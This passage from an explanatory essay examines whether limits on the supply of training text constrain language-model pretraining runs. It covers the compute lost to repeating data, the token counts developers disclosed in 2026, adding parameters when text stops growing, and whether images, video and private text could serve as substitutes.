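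The table shows how many passes that means for datasets of 36 trillion and 100 trillion distinct tokens. The first is the size of Qwen3's dataset if it contained no repeats, and the second would require most of the good text on the web. The "compute lost" columns apply the corrected Chinchilla formula and Muennighoff and colleagues' discount for repeated text. They assume the developer finds the best balance between more passes and a larger model, which usually means somewhat fewer passes than the table shows.

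| Run (FLOP) | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens wanted (trillions) | Passes through 36 trillion | Compute lost | Passes through 100 trillion | Compute lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 | 120 | 280 | 8 | 16% | 3 | 4% |
| 4 × 10^27 | 240 | 400 | 11 | 23% | 4 | 7% |
| 5 × 10^28 | 120 | 1,000 | 28 | 47% | 10 | 21% |
| 5 × 10^28 | 240 | 1,400 | 39 | 57% | 14 | 28% |

A developer with 36 trillion tokens could still do the smaller run, but would waste up to a quarter of its compute. The larger run would waste about half, so the developer would probably have a better use for a $140 billion system. Nesov suggests training on video. Even with 100 trillion tokens of text, the larger run would waste a substantial share of its compute.

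These estimated losses could be too low. The discount comes from datasets of less than a trillion tokens, and Chai and Xiong found that repeats lose their value sooner than it implies. A commenter on Nesov's essay also suggested that very large datasets already repeat the same ideas in different words. Twenty explanations of the Schrödinger equation may teach a model little more physics than ten, so a dataset of tens of trillions of tokens might be worth repeating only once or twice.

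Another commenter replied that text contains many rare subjects. A model may still have learned little about a subject that appears once in every hundred billion tokens, and more text gives it more examples. This explains why fresh text keeps helping, but it doesn't show how well repeated text works at that scale. Nobody in the discussion had evidence from a dataset that large.

Demand for text may also grow more slowly once spending on compute stops rising. Nesov expects the compute of leading training systems to grow about 3.55-fold a year until spending reaches its limit, perhaps around 2029, and then only 1.4-fold a year as chips improve. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the text needed for a leading run would then grow by 18% a year instead of 88%. If money and text become scarce at about the same time, it will again be hard to tell which one limited the size of runs.

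### What developers disclosed in 2026

The largest token counts in the technical reports considered here come from DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two mixture-of-experts models, Pro with 49 billion active parameters and Flash with 13 billion. DeepSeek trained Pro on 33 trillion tokens and Flash on 32 trillion, more than twice as many as it used for DeepSeek-V3. By the usual rule, Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and Flash 2.5 × 10^24. Pro's run used about three times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's but a quarter as much as Llama 3.1 405B's.

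Text does not seem to have limited Pro's size. The corpus had more than 32 trillion tokens, so DeepSeek made only about one pass through it on average. DeepSeek used about 670 tokens per active parameter, well above Nesov's ratio of 240. At his ratio, one pass through the same text would have supported a run almost three times as large, and four passes would have supported a run of nearly 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

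DeepSeek had to work to get good text. It removed mass-produced, automatically generated web pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, collected more text in other languages, and prioritized long documents such as scientific papers. If much of the new text on the web is machine-made, the supply of human-written text is growing more slowly than the number of pages.

Other developers used less. *Motif 3* (2026) reports about 12.5 trillion tokens for a model that emphasizes technical reasoning and Korean. Its tokenizer can treat several words as one token, so the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with the other tokenizers its developers tested. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a total of about 8.2 trillion tokens, in stages of 6.4, 1.4, 0.22 and 0.14 trillion. The developers had planned about 8 trillion for the first stage but stopped it with about 1.6 trillion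 left.

Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, compared with 32 billion active in Kimi K2. Even if Moonshot had trained K3 on only the 15.5 trillion tokens reported in *Kimi K2*, it would have needed more than three times as much compute as it used for K2.

In 2025, Moonshot had described good human text as scarce, but it still thought larger pretraining runs were worthwhile. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter's summary, the company criticised open developers for making rapid progress in reinforcement learning and test-time compute while barely enlarging their models and datasets. Moonshot also reported that it used compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as with Kimi K2, although much of that gain came from changes to the model's design.

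If demand had followed the historical trend, the largest datasets would have had nearly 60 trillion tokens in 2026. DeepSeek's 33 trillion is a little over half of that, and less than the 36 to 40 trillion that Alibaba and Meta had reported in April 2025. This gives reason to doubt the demand curve, at least for open developers. It is much weaker evidence about the frontier, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed no token counts for their leading models of 2023–2025, and outsiders cannot tell whether those companies were on the curve even then. A run of 10^25 FLOP also does not show how a developer would cope at 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

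### Adding parameters when text stops growing

If the text runs out, developers can keep adding parameters. Villalobos and colleagues tested this strategy with a simple calculation. They fixed the training text at 300 trillion tokens and used the Chinchilla formula to estimate how the loss would fall as the number of parameters grew. A compute-optimal model for that much text would have 15 trillion parameters and take 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP to train.

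Adding parameters does not reduce the loss that comes from limited text, so the gains from a larger model level off. The next table uses the corrected constants to show how much compute would give the same loss if the amount of text could grow too.

| Parameters and compute, compared with the start | Equivalent compute-optimal increase |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.5 times |
| 100 times | 19 times |
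| 1,000 times | 34 times |
| No limit | 56 times |

Epoch AI rounds that ceiling to two orders of magnitude. Getting close to it would take two to three orders of magnitude more compute. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could keep progress going, though at a slowing pace, for another three to six years.

In practice, most of the benefit would have to come from the first tenfold increase in parameters, which would already bring the model to 150 trillion, about 30 times the highest outside guess for GPT-4.5. A hundredfold increase would leave only 0.2 tokens per parameter, too few for the formula to be reliable. The 300 trillion tokens also include repeats, and larger models benefit less from repeated text. So adding parameters could ease the limit for a few years, but the resulting models might be too expensive to use.

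### Images, video and private text

Developers can also make a run larger by adding data other than text. Moonshot, for example, made Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. Adding non-text data allows larger runs when text is short, but that data may not teach a model much about language, mathematics or code.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the stock of images is equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens. One study suggested that an image holds at least as much information as three tokens, while image models often use hundreds per image, so they counted each image as 30 tokens and multiplied by the number of photographs people take in ten years. Most of those photographs are presumably on private phones rather than the public web, so the estimate is probably more than any one developer could obtain.

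The paper's figure of 1,350 trillion tokens for video seems to contain an arithmetic error. At 30 tokens a second, ten years of YouTube uploads (about 10 trillion seconds) would make 300 trillion tokens, but the paper gives 100 trillion. The paper then divides by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic to include other sites, so the total should be about 4,000 trillion.

If video were as useful as text, adding the higher figure to the 510 trillion tokens of raw text on the indexed web would postpone the crossing by about two and a half years, compared with a year and a half for the published figure. But counting every second of video as a separate picture is generous, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

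Learning from video is also harder. A commenter under *Slowdown After 2028* cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that a language model chooses the next token from perhaps 65,000 options, whereas the next frame of a video has vastly more possibilities. There is some evidence that training on one kind of data can help a model learn from another. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Aghajanyan and colleagues that found such benefits in models trained on an even mix of text and another medium. It is unclear how much text a trillion tokens of video could replace.

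Genomics and astronomy produce even more data, equivalent to perhaps a million trillion tokens in one year. This data is noisy and very repetitive, and nobody has shown that it would improve a language model.

Private text would help less than its size suggests. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms and messaging apps together would delay a text shortage by about a year and a half. Email might add another 625 trillion tokens a year, on the guess that a tenth of messages are unique and average 50 words. Using any of this text would raise serious privacy and legal problems.

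The same researchers estimate that Facebook alone holds about 100 trillion tokens of posts and comments. If Meta could use 10% to 40% of those tokens, the range they assume for web pages, it would gain 10 to 40 trillion tokens. That could double the dataset it had for Llama 4, though the texts are short, averaging 60 tokens for posts and 26 for comments.
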